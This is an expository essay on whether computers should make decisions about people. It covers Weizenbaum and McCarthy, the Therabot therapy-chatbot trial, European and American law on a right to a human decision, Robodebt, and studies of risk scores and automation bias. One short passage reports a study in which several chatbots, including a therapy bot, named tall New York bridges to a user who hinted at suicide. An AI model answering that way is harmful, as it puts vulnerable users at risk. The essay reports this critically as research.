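Weizenbaum makes two claims in his book that are easy to confuse. The first is that computers cannot judge as people do, because they lack something that human judgement needs. The second is that computers should not make certain decisions even if they can make them correctly. Better computers could disprove the first claim but not the second, which is a moral claim. Weizenbaum considered the moral claim more important, and wrote that he rejected Colby's proposal because it was immoral, whether or not it was technically feasible.

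Weizenbaum's argument from lived experience supports both claims, though not equally well. People learn what loneliness, trust and loss are by having bodies, growing up in families and knowing that they will die. A computer has none of this, so he held that its intelligence must always be alien to human concerns. He allowed that it might reach the right decision in court or in a clinic, but only on grounds that no person should accept. He applied the same reasoning to people, and thought that every culture has matters that an outsider cannot decide responsibly.

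This argument would also rule out some people whose help or judgement we value. A therapist who has never lost a child can help a parent who has, and people sometimes prefer an outsider's judgement because the insiders have taken sides. Modern chatbots have had no childhood, but they learn from far more accounts of grief than any therapist could read, so it is risky to infer that they cannot respond helpfully.

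Respect for the person gives the moral claim better support. Weizenbaum called any project "obscene" if it would substitute a computer for a human function involving respect, understanding and love. He had fled Nazi Germany as a boy, and he feared a science that treated people as objects to process. This is an argument from dignity, and it does not depend on the computer making mistakes. It applies most clearly to replacing a judge, since a defendant cannot decline the sentence. European law later gave people a limited right to a human decision. A patient who knows she is typing to a program, and prefers it, has exercised some judgement of her own, and overruling her is not obviously respectful.

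Weizenbaum also opposed projects whose side effects would be irreversible and hard to foresee, unless they met a pressing human need that nothing else could readily meet. His example was speech recognition, which he expected to help governments listen to telephone calls. It has made mass eavesdropping easier, but it also lets people write when they cannot use their hands. The rule depends heavily on who decides what counts as a pressing need, and Colby could have said that a hospital full of untreated patients qualified.

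The book also draws on Wiener to make an argument about responsibility. Many people write a large program over many years, until nobody understands all of it, and officials then follow its results as if nobody had chosen them. Weizenbaum's example was the secret American bombing of Cambodia, in which the Pentagon's computers turned true reports of the raids into false ones. When this came out, the country's most senior military officer regretted that the military had become a slave to "these damned computers". People had decided to falsify the reports, but officials who would rather not answer for what they did can blame a computer that nobody can question.

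### McCarthy's review

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and ran the Stanford laboratory where Colby worked, reviewed Weizenbaum's book in 1976 under the title "An Unreasonable Book". Weizenbaum had attacked him in print for asking what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. McCarthy stood by the question but changed "tell" to "eventually tell". He called the book "moralistic and incoherent" and warned that officials could use a word as vague as "obscene" to stop any research they disliked.

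John McCarthy wrote that using a program as a therapist "would be moral if it would cure people", but added that computer science was not up to it, and that perhaps psychiatrists were not either. This directly challenges Weizenbaum's moral objection. If a patient will recover with the program and stay ill without it, anyone who wants to withhold it has to explain how the patient benefits from staying ill.

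McCarthy was right that Weizenbaum's argument was vague. Weizenbaum never gave a test for deciding which functions require respect and love, and many human officials carry out such functions with neither. An expert's judgement also does not necessarily beat a simple formula, as the psychologist Paul Meehl had argued since the 1950s.

The best reply to McCarthy is that people sometimes want or are owed more than a cure. Suppose two defendants are each correctly sentenced to five years in prison, one by a judge who has listened to her and can explain the sentence to her face, the other by a computer. The second defendant can reasonably complain that nobody considered her case, even if she can find no mistake in the sentence. Some patients, too, want another person to know what happened to them. A program can't provide that, and it misleads any patient it convinces otherwise.

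This reply works better for courts than for therapy. Someone who wants to stop having panic attacks may not care who or what helps her. The reply supports offering every patient a human therapist, but it hardly justifies withholding a program from people who would otherwise have no therapist.

### Therabot

McCarthy's condition was untestable in 1976, but researchers at Dartmouth College have since made a start. In March 2025 Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues published a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot built on a generative language model that they had trained on examples of therapy. They recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The table gives the average fall in symptom scores since the start of the trial:

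| Symptoms | Therabot, 4 weeks | Waiting list, 4 weeks | Therabot, 8 weeks | Waiting list, 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 6.13 | 2.63 | 7.93 | 4.22 |
| Anxiety | 2.32 | 0.13 | 3.18 | 1.11 |
| Eating disorders | 9.83 | 1.66 | 10.23 | 3.70 |

Each row uses a different questionnaire, so the rows can't be compared. For depression, people with Therabot improved by 6.13 points and people on the waiting list, who had no chatbot, improved by 2.63, so the advantage of having Therabot was 3.5 points. That is still a large effect by the usual standards.

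A waiting list is a weak comparison, though, because people who get a new treatment expect to feel better, while people who have to wait may be disappointed, and both can affect how they fill in a questionnaire. The trial did not compare Therabot with a human therapist, or even with a chatbot that made friendly conversation. It followed people for only eight weeks, and its designers had also built Therabot. Staff also read the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct unsuitable replies, such as medical advice. They did so after the replies had gone out, so they were on the loop.

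Chatbots without such staff can fail badly. In another study from 2025, Jared Moore and colleagues told several chatbots that the user had just lost a job, then asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres, a question that could signal suicidal intent. Some, including a commercial therapy chatbot, named bridges.

The trial is evidence against a blanket claim that computers cannot do what therapists do, because reducing symptoms is a large part of a therapist's job. It is much weaker evidence about computers' judgement, because staff handled some of the hardest moments. Symptom scores cannot refute the claim that it is wrong to give such work to a computer even when the computer succeeds. A good result only makes that claim harder to defend, because it implies that some people should go without help that works. Longer trials could test one part of the moral case, the prediction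 of harmful side effects, by checking whether users withdrew from other people.

Participants in the trial rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a human therapist. McCarthy could have taken this as a sign that the treatment worked as it should, while Weizenbaum would have seen it as his secretary's reaction on a larger scale.

### Illinois keeps the therapist

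In August 2025, about four months after the trial appeared, Illinois restricted AI therapy through the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy in the state. Therapists may use AI for paperwork and, with the patient's consent, for tasks such as transcribing sessions. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions or communicate with patients as a therapist would. A licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan that AI drafts. Violators can be fined up to $10,000 per violation.

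State officials defended the law mainly by saying it would protect patients from unqualified products. They also said it would protect the jobs of thousands of mental health workers, and the state's association of social workers had supported it. As with the mule spinners, an interest in protecting jobs does not make the safety argument wrong. But the law has no exception for a program that proves safe and effective. That omission is hard to justify on grounds of safety alone, though a legislator who agreed with Weizenbaum would not have wanted such an exception.

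The act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. A company therefore could not sell Therabot as a therapist in Illinois, however good its results, but a general-purpose chatbot that makes no such claim can probably still discuss a user's depression without human supervision.

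## The legal right to a decision by a person

In January 1978, about two years after Weizenbaum's book appeared, France enacted a law that limited decisions about people based on computer profiles. The law covered courts, government offices and private companies, whereas Illinois later restricted AI in one profession. The European Union took up the French idea in 1995 and again in 2016, and the idea is now the best-known legal form of the argument from dignity. Lawyers still disagree about how much a person has to do before a decision counts as theirs.

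### SAFARI and the French law

The law grew out of a scandal in 1974, when the press revealed that the government was planning SAFARI, a system that would use each citizen's social security number in every public file so that officials could easily link them. CNIL's *Premier rapport au Président de la République et au Parlement* (1980), the first report of the data protection authority that the law created, recalls the fear that the state would begin a "hunt for the French". The government stopped new links between files unless the prime minister approved them, and asked a twelve-member commission to propose rules. In 1975 the commission argued that computing changed how people reason and who holds power. It thought the country needed an independent body to watch over these changes more than it needed a heavy set of legal rules.

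SAFARI would have linked records without necessarily making decisions, but Parliament dealt with decisions too. The final text, in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), opens by declaring that computing must serve every citizen and must not harm human identity, human rights, private life or liberty.

Article 2 sets a stricter rule for courts than for anyone else. If a program describes a man as impulsive and likely to steal, a judge assessing his behaviour may not base the decision on that profile, even in part. An employer or a ministry may take the profile into account but may not rely on it alone. Article 3 gives the man a right to know and challenge both the information and the reasoning behind any automated result used against him. If he disputes a record, the organisation that holds it must normally prove that it is correct.

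France has kept the distinction between courts and everyone else. When Parliament revised the law in 2018 to fit new European rules, *Amendement n° CL104* (Forteza, 2018) restated the ban for court decisions in more modern wording, and the committee adopted it.

### From Article 15 to Article 22

The EU's data protection directive of 1995 required member states to include a similar right in their own laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in May 2018, binds companies and public bodies directly. The think tank Future of Privacy Forum (2022) traces Article 22 of the GDPR to Article 15 of the directive and to earlier national law.

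| Law | What it restricts | Exceptions | What the person may demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| French law of 1978, Articles 2 and 3 | Court decisions that rest on an automated profile; administrative and private decisions that rest on nothing else | None in these articles | To know and contest the information and the reasoning |
| Directive of 1995, Article 15 | Decisions with legal or significant effects that rest solely on automated processing meant to evaluate the person, such as their work or creditworthiness | Contracts, if the person gets what they asked for or has safeguards, such as a chance to give their view; decisions that a law authorises with safeguards | Not to be subject to the decision; under Article 12, to know the logic behind it |
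| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rest solely on automated processing, including profiling | Decisions necessary for a contract; decisions that EU or national law authorises with safeguards; explicit consent | Under the contract and consent exceptions, to have a person intervene, to give their view and to contest the decision; under other articles, meaningful information about the logic |

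Article 15 had little practical effect. It applied only if there was a decision, the decision had serious effects, it rested solely on automated processing, and the processing evaluated the person. Bygrave, in *Minding the machine*, compared the right to a house of cards because it collapsed if any condition was missing. An employer might avoid it by having a manager approve the computer's choice.

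The legal scholar Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), finds little evidence of why the drafters wanted Article 15. The European Commission did give one reason when it explained its draft in 1992. It feared that a computer's result would look so objective that a human decision-maker would give it too much weight and abandon their own responsibility. Article 15 was a poor remedy for this automation bias, because a decision may no longer be "solely" automated once an official has taken part, even if that official always agrees with the computer.

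The regulators who advised the EU on data protection tried to close this gap. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) state that a company can't escape Article 22 by having someone routinely apply the computer's results without influencing them. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

Mendoza and Bygrave (2017), in *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, think Article 22 looks stronger than Article 15 but have doubts about it. One reason for doubt is that a company relying on the contract or consent exception may let a computer decide and provide a person only afterwards, to anyone who asks, which makes the right to a human decision a right to appeal to a human in those cases.

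### Why the United States took another course

Jones (2017) argues in *The right to a human in the loop* that Europeans and Americans made different political choices about the same machines. European lawmakers gave people a right to a human in the loop to protect their dignity, while Americans promoted full automation because they saw computers as fair and objective.

*Does Technology Drive Law?* (Jones, 2017) describes how this happened. In 1973 a committee of the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare proposed that people should be able to find out what their records contained, correct them, and stop others from using them for new purposes without consent. The committee discussed computers at length but recommended the same safeguards for paper files. It reasoned that any system of personal records could cause problems, and that the line between automated and manual systems was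 hard to draw. The department also wanted accurate records because it was trying to remove errors and overpayments from welfare.

Congress regulated credit agencies in 1970 and the federal government's own records in 1974. The laws gave Americans rights to see and correct these records but no general right concerning automated decisions. Jones points out that American businesses had prospered with tabulating machines since the early 1900s, so it was hard to say when computers had become something new. After the atrocities earlier in the century, Europeans had more reason to fear what a state could do with personal information.

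The two sides had much the same computers, so the technology can't explain why their laws differed. Dignity probably explains only part of it. The French debate began with a fear of the state's power, and neither Article 15 nor Article 22 mentions dignity. The right also protects dignity only weakly, because it gives way whenever a contract requires it. The French rule for courts reflects dignity better, because a defendant cannot waive it.

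The American approach has a practical advantage. Somebody who loses a benefit because of a wrong date of birth needs the record corrected more than they need a sympathetic official. But a right to correct the facts does not help when the facts are accurate and the computer produces a bad decision from them.

American courts have since moved a little closer to Europe. Huq cites *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled on the use of a computer-generated risk score in sentencing. The court allowed judges to use the score, but not as the deciding factor in whether an offender could safely stay in the community. The French law of 1978 would have barred a judge from basing the decision on such a score even in part.

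### How a credit score became a decision

SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender turned down a loan applicant, known in the court papers as OQ, after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA for an explanation and for the removal of data that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but treated the items it had used and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it had not decided anything, because the lender was free to use the score as it chose.

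The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. OQ then went to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's highest court how to read Article 22. SCHUFA had reason to be confident, because the only ruling on Article 15 that Huq had found, a German one, had placed credit scoring outside the article.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), disagreed. It reasoned as follows:

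1. Article 22 applies if there is a decision, if the decision rests solely on automated processing, and if it has a legal or similarly significant effect.
2. "Decision" has a broad meaning, which can include the calculation of a score.
3. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, and this was profiling.
4. A poor score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score itself had a significant effect on the applicant.

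The court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The bank could say that its own officer had decided, and it could not explain a score it had not calculated. SCHUFA could explain the score, but the rules on automated decisions would not require it to, so the applicant might get no explanation from either. The court therefore held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

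In Baum and Laux's terms, an officer who has to sign every refusal is a gate. The court cared how much difference the gate made. Suppose an officer sees 200 applicants with poor scores. If she refuses 198 of them, the score has practically determined the outcomes, but if she approves 60, it has not. The court did not say where the line falls between these two cases. A bank that wants to be sure of complying has to let its officers disagree with the score fairly often, which removes some of the reason for buying one.

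The ruling did not guarantee OQ a human decision, because Article 22 lets national laws authorise automated ones. Michalsons, a law firm, notes that the case went back to Wiesbaden to settle whether a German exemption allowed this one. The ruling had a more certain effect on who must answer questions, since a company that makes an automated decision owes the person meaningful information about the logic behind it. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled, in an Austrian case about a mobile phone contract, that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, and that handing over a complicated formula is not enough.

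### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

Article 22 protects the person whom a decision affects. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, concerns the person who watches the machine. It covers "high-risk" systems, including many that assess people for jobs, credit or public benefits. Their makers must design them so that an overseer can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is going wrong
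- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the results correctly
- disregard, override or reverse a result, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The organisation that uses the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a system identifies somebody from a distance, for instance by their face, two people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

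This describes well what a supervisor needs, and it answers some of Bainbridge's complaints about jobs that nobody had designed. But apart from the rule about identification, it requires only that the overseer be able to step in, so an overseer on the loop can let every result through. Article 14 also sets no limit on the number of cases, so a reviewer with 2.4 minutes for each might have all these powers and no time to use them. Experiments can test whether reviewers correct errors, and *Putting a human in the loop* found that people were more willing to use an algorithm when they could monitor and adjust its recommendations, but that the resulting decisions were less accurate.

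In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) use the term "MABA-MABA trap" for the mistake of adding a person and expecting the problem to go away. The name comes from the initials of "men are better at" and "machines are better at", the two columns of Fitts's list. Lawmakers who fall into the trap assume that a person and a machine together will have the strengths of both, when they may have the weaknesses of both. Lawmakers would be less likely to make this mistake if they first decided what the person was there to do. Article 14 states that purpose only in general terms, as reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

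Article 14 was due to apply to uses such as hiring and credit from 2 August 2026, but amendments that entered into force six days earlier postponed this to 2 December 2027. From 2 August 2028, it will also apply to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

### Britain, Brussels and California

Some governments have begun to loosen the right. Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it. Since February 2026, British organisations have generally been free to make significant decisions by computer alone, provided they tell the person affected and let them give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The act also defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, which writes the regulators'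 interpretation into law.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a similar change of emphasis. The proposal would reword Article 22 as a list of the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The July 2026 amendments changed the AI Act but not Article 22. The Commission's new wording would need approval from the European Parliament and the member states.

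Companies save money if people review decisions only on request. If a lender refuses 10,000 applicants and 2 per cent of them ask for a review, its staff have to read 200 files instead of 10,000. Each of those 200 applicants may get a more careful reading than anyone would if staff had to read every file. No person reviews the other 9,800 refusals, and some of those applicants will not have asked for a review because they did not know they could.

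California moved in the other direction on dismissals in 2026, banning those decided by AI alone. The governor had vetoed an earlier, union-backed bill in October 2025. The word "alone" raises the same difficulty as "solely" does in Europe, because it doesn't settle how closely a manager must review the computer's recommendation before dismissing a worker.

### Huq's case against a general right

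Huq thinks a general right to a human decision is a mistake, at least where a government is distributing benefits or using force. He considers four possible grounds for it: that people might decide more accurately than machines, that those affected might need a chance to take part and hear reasons, that a machine might be unable to reason or to treat someone as an individual, and that machine decisions might harm society more widely, for instance by shifting power. He concludes that none justifies the right in general.

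He argues in part that human and machine decisions are less different than they look. People choose what a machine should predict and which data it should learn from, so people take part in both kinds of decision, and the dispute is about when. Human minds are opaque too. An official can give a respectable reason for a refusal without knowing what prompted it, and can apply a stereotype while believing she has considered the individual.

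His examples support both sides. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to public pressure and stopped using a program that was very good at predicting which houses had dangerous water pipes. The people who then chose the houses found far fewer dangerous pipes. On the other side, an Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor could not get federal housing help because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, and the error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it.

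Jones (2015), in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, adds an objection based on equality. A computer that applies one rule to everybody may treat people more equally than officials did. If some people can ask for a human decision instead, officials may again favour the people they have always favoured. This is a risk wherever reviewers have a lot of discretion, and confident, well-educated applicants are probably the most likely to ask for a human reviewer.

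Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead, and he would build due process, privacy and equality into it. In statistics, a score is well calibrated if the risks it predicts match how often the events happen, so about 200 of every 1,000 people given a 20 per cent risk of default should default. But a bank that refuses all 1,000 also turns away about 800 people who would have repaid. Good calibration does not help them, and a human reviewer can help only by learning something the score leaves out. If the reviewer has only the score and the same data, Huq's right is probably more useful than the right to a human decision, which he rejects.

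He accepts that governments should not use machines where there is no good measure of what they want to predict, or where the decision requires a moral judgement. The second limit applies to more decisions than he seems to intend, including bail, which he considers suitable for machines because courts handle many cases and have plenty of data. A program may be able to estimate the chance that a defendant will fail to return to court, but somebody still has to decide how large a chance justifies locking up a person who has not been convicted. Legislators could set that threshold in advance for everyone, but then nobody would consider a defendant's unusual reason for needing to be released.

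### A judge who could stand in the dock

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson made a narrower case for human judges in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argue that equality requires judges to be able to change places with the people they judge. A judge who sends somebody to prison is subject to the same criminal law and could, in principle, be the next defendant, whereas a computer could not. Like Weizenbaum's moral objection, this argument does not depend on whether judges or computers get more cases right.

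Their argument differs from Rahwan's claim that people are more careful if they will suffer for their mistakes. A judge does not suffer for an unjust sentence the way a pilot dies in his own crash, but the judge does share the defendant's position under the law. That may make judges less willing to accept punishments they could not bear themselves, which would be a practical benefit. The main point, though, is that a defendant can accept a fellow citizen's right to judge her, even if she thinks this one has judged badly.

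One objection is that judges and defendants rarely trade places in practice. Few judges are likely to be poor or to stand trial for burglary, and a youth court judge will never be fifteen again. Even if it is enough that they could trade places in principle, that may mean little to a defendant who has nothing in common with the judge. Juries meet the requirement better because jurors are ordinary people who go back to living under the same law. Huq, too, thinks the American right to a jury trial would be hard to reconcile with a verdict by machine.

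The theory is most convincing for criminal courts, where one person condemns another on behalf of everyone, and much less convincing for credit. A loan officer could be refused a loan one day, but most applicants want the money or an explanation, and few would feel insulted to hear that no fellow citizen had considered them. The French Parliament got this distinction about right in 1978, when it made its strictest rule for courts. It also saw that the judge's presence was not enough, because a judge who follows a computer profile could still be a defendant one day but is no longer the source of the judgement.

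### People who only appear to decide

*Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) distinguishes whether a person has a meaningful influence on a particular case from whether a person appears to, and examines what happens when appearances mislead. Nobody is misled by a traditional trial, which is openly human, or a lottery, which is openly mechanical. People may prefer a lottery because nobody's opinion of them can affect the result.

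A system can mislead people about who controls it in two ways. It may seem to involve a person when a machine has full control, as with a chatbot that passes for a human adviser. Or it may seem automatic while people do the work out of sight, as with a delivery robot that a remote driver steers. Companies have reasons to create both impressions, since the appearance of a person reassures customers who dislike machines, and a claim of full automation can attract buyers before the technology is ready.

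Brennan-Marquez and colleagues identify two kinds of harm. The first is to the individual, who misunderstands the situation and loses a real chance to contest the decision. Someone who pleads with a chatbot because she thinks it can make an exception also suffers an indignity, even if she never finds out. The second harm is to public debate. Citizens cannot decide whether they want machines to make a certain kind of decision if they believe people still make it.

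Appearances have some value of their own. Judges must withdraw from a case if they would seem biased, even if they would have been fair, because people need to be able to trust the court. But this rule only adds to the requirement that judges be fair. An official who only appears to decide gains people's trust without making the decision that would justify it.

A token official can even leave a person worse off than an openly automated decision would. Under Article 22, someone who knows that a computer refused her can often demand human intervention, give her side and contest the result. If the letter has an officer's name on it, the company can claim that these rights do not apply. Under the regulators' guidelines, a token gesture does not count as human involvement, but the applicant cannot see whether the officer read her file or was free to disagree with the score. The best evidence would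 be a record of how often the company's officers disagree with the score, but usually only the company has it.

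## Benefit debts and bail: what human reviewers add

How often officers disagree with a computer can show that they influence its decisions, but they may be making those decisions worse. In Australia's well-documented Robodebt scheme, the government stopped checking the possible debts a computer flagged and did great harm. But experiments with judges, students and doctors have found that many reviewers overrule a machine when it is right or follow it when it is wrong.

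### What officers checked before Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 Australia's Department of Human Services, which runs the benefits office Centrelink, tried to recover overpaid benefits by comparing the income people had reported while on benefits with what their employers had told the tax office. The department had made such comparisons for years, using an older procedure that the Royal Commission into the scheme described in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). A computer picked out the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment, about 20,000 a year. An officer read each file, contacted the person and, if the figures still did not match, required the employer to provide more detail. The department could raise a debt only after these checks.

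Robodebt removed most of these steps. A letter told the recipient to go online and explain the discrepancy, and nobody asked the employer when the person had worked. If the recipient did not answer, or confirmed the employer's annual figure, the computer spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year. It then calculated a debt and usually added a 10 per cent penalty.

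The savings depended on keeping officers out of the process, so the department left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters. It asked people for details of earnings from as long as five years earlier, although its website had told them to keep payslips for six months. In pilots in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people contacted the department. It still began sending 20,000 letters a week in September 2016, about the number of files its officers had reviewed in a year.

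Before Robodebt, officers were in the loop, because no debt arose until one of them had examined the file. Under Robodebt the recipient was on the loop, at least in theory, since the debt went ahead unless they stopped it. People who had changed address often did not know about the debt.

### How averaging created a debt

Australian law bases these benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight. Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Under a simplified rule, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $150 a fortnight. Her annual income of $13,000 averages $500 over 26 fortnights. From that average, the computer calculates that she was overpaid $175 in each fortnight on benefit. Over 13 fortnights this produces a debt of $2,275, plus a penalty of $227.50,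 although she was paid correctly. Students were especially likely to have uneven earnings within a tax year because, as Austaxpolicy points out, the Australian tax and academic years do not coincide.

Deanna Amato, who had worked in a café while studying, received a demand of this kind. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019), Centrelink paid her $2,882.20 between April and June 2012, and in March 2018 it demanded $3,215.38, made up of an alleged overpayment of $2,924.28 and a penalty of $291.10. The alleged overpayment was more than she had received in those months, partly because the calculation included a fortnight in which Centrelink had paid her nothing.

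The letters went to an old address. Amato learned of the debt in January 2019, after the government had taken her whole tax refund of $1,709.87. When she rang the following month, an officer checked the calculation, corrected the starting date and reduced the demand to $2,754.82, but kept the averaging. After Amato went to court, the department finally used its powers to ask her former employer and her bank what she had earned. The department then put the overpayment at $1.48 and wiped the debt, according to Victoria Legal Aid.

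A human reviewer had therefore looked at Amato's case and corrected the small mistake but missed the large one. The officer applied the same rule as the computer, treating an average as evidence of what Amato had earned. Another conscientious officer with the same instructions would probably have missed the large mistake too.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement of a class action over the scheme. According to his judgment (Murphy, 2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. It later refunded the money and cancelled the remaining debts. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further $475 million in compensation. Some of the 433,000 had probably been overpaid, but averaging could not establish which ones.

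### What happened to the warnings

Officials identified the central mistake before the scheme began. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes an email of November 2014 in which David Mason, an acting director in the Department of Social Services, called the proposal "flawed" because the law required income to be assessed fortnightly. The department's own lawyers raised the same concern. In February 2015 a briefing told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. About two weeks later, a draft for Cabinet said that no new legislation was needed. The draft did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the method of calculation would stay the same.

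Frontline staff objected too. Riotact (2023) quotes a former Centrelink employee who told the Royal Commission that colleagues had recognised averaging as unfair and illegal "from day one". They said so at staff meetings, and managers told them in strong terms not to raise it. SBS reports that a later inquiry into officials' conduct found that senior leaders' intimidating behaviour had made employees feel unable to report risks. Under the old procedure, an officer who distrusted an average could ask for payslips before raising a debt, but once the computer raised debts by itself, officers could only complain.

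People outside the department also had chances to stop the scheme. Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals repeatedly set debts aside because an average did not prove what someone had earned. The department recalculated those debts and went on averaging everyone else's income. It could do this quietly because the tribunal did not publish these decisions. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported that the system's debts were accurate given the available information. Ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was sound. In August 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that the averaging was not permissible, but nobody had the advice finalised or acted on it. The government gave up the practice in November 2019, days before it conceded Amato's case.

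Deciding who should be held responsible for this took longer than the scheme had lasted. The Royal Commission referred six people to the anti-corruption authorities in July 2023, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission published *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), its report on the investigation into them, in March 2026.

Robodebt is good evidence for the old procedure, in which officers collected facts that the computer lacked. It is weaker evidence for human judgement in general, because people designed the scheme, hid its main defect from Cabinet and defended it for years. The computer's arithmetic was also crude, so a program that predicts well would be a harder test of whether a reviewer adds anything.

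### Meehl and the broken leg

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl gathered about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions with a formula's, on matters such as whether a student would succeed, a prisoner would reoffend or a patient would recover. The formula did at least as well as the experts in all but one study.

In one of these studies, college counsellors predicted freshmen's grades after interviewing each student and reading test results, a personal history and notes from an earlier interview. A formula that used only the student's school record and an aptitude test was more accurate. The extra information apparently made the counsellors' predictions worse. One likely reason is that people, unlike a formula, weigh the same facts differently from one case to the next.

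Later research has mostly supported Meehl, though less dramatically. William Grove and colleagues (2000) analysed 136 studies and found that formulas were on average about 10 per cent more accurate than experts. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and experts in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two were about equal.

Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. The formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the person knows that he has just broken his leg. Meehl worried that experts would make such exceptions too often, for details that did not matter.

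This helps to distinguish Centrelink's officers from the college counsellors. The officers were useful because they obtained decisive facts, such as what somebody's payslip showed they had earned in a fortnight, and they could have been quite poor at judging character and still done this. An interview with a student gives only a vague indication of how the student will do next year.

### Judges with risk scores

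A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial has to predict whether that person will return to court and stay out of trouble. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score and made release without money bail the default for people with low or moderate scores. Judges could decide otherwise if they gave a reason.

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied more than a million Kentucky criminal cases from before and after the change. Judges demanded money bail less often at first, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and over time the judges returned to their old habits. If they had followed the recommendations, about 90 per cent of defendants would have been released immediately without paying, but only 29 per cent were. Missed court dates and pretrial crime rose slightly. Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges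 were more likely to overrule a lenient recommendation for Black moderate-risk defendants than for similar white defendants.

So Kentucky's judges had real discretion and used it constantly. It is harder to establish whether they used it well, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) got round this problem by comparing judges in another American city who had different habits but received similar cases. They found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked and reacted less to striking events.

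The trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided some of these difficulties by leaving to chance whether a judge saw a risk report. From 2017 the court provided or withheld the report depending on whether the case number was even or odd. The report's scores and recommended release conditions were based on nine facts about the defendant's age and criminal history. Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial and found that the report made little difference overall to the judges' decisions or to what defendants did afterwards.

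In 2025 Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and others used the same trial to ask whether the judges or the algorithm made better decisions about cash bail. The algorithm's recommendations did not make the judges more accurate. But replacing the judges with the risk score or a large language model would have produced worse results, largely because the algorithms would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it.

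This finding is a problem for anyone who thinks Meehl settled the matter. A formula that uses nine facts may miss things a judge can learn in a short hearing, though the algorithm might have looked better with a different threshold for cash bail. The same judges handled cases with and without the report, so they may have applied what they learned from the scores to cases without them, which would hide some of the effect. The result comes from one county and an old-fashioned formula, but it shows that a court cannot assume the machine is the better judge just because machines usually do well in studies of prediction.

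### Following a machine that is wrong

Besides overruling good advice, people may also follow bad advice. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) tested this by having eighty students fly a simulated aircraft. The students had to keep it on course and respond to changes on a set of gauges. Half had a computer that monitored the gauges and gave them instructions. These were usually right, and the students knew that the gauges were always correct.

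When the computer failed to announce an event, students who relied on it caught the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without a computer. When the computer recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it in about 65 per cent of cases. Automation bias therefore led to errors of omission when the computer missed an event and errors of commission when its recommendation was wrong.

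Students who are not flying real aircraft may be less careful than professionals, but training does not remove the problem. In a trial published as a preprint in 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI, and asked them to diagnose the cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent, and the others about 85 per cent.

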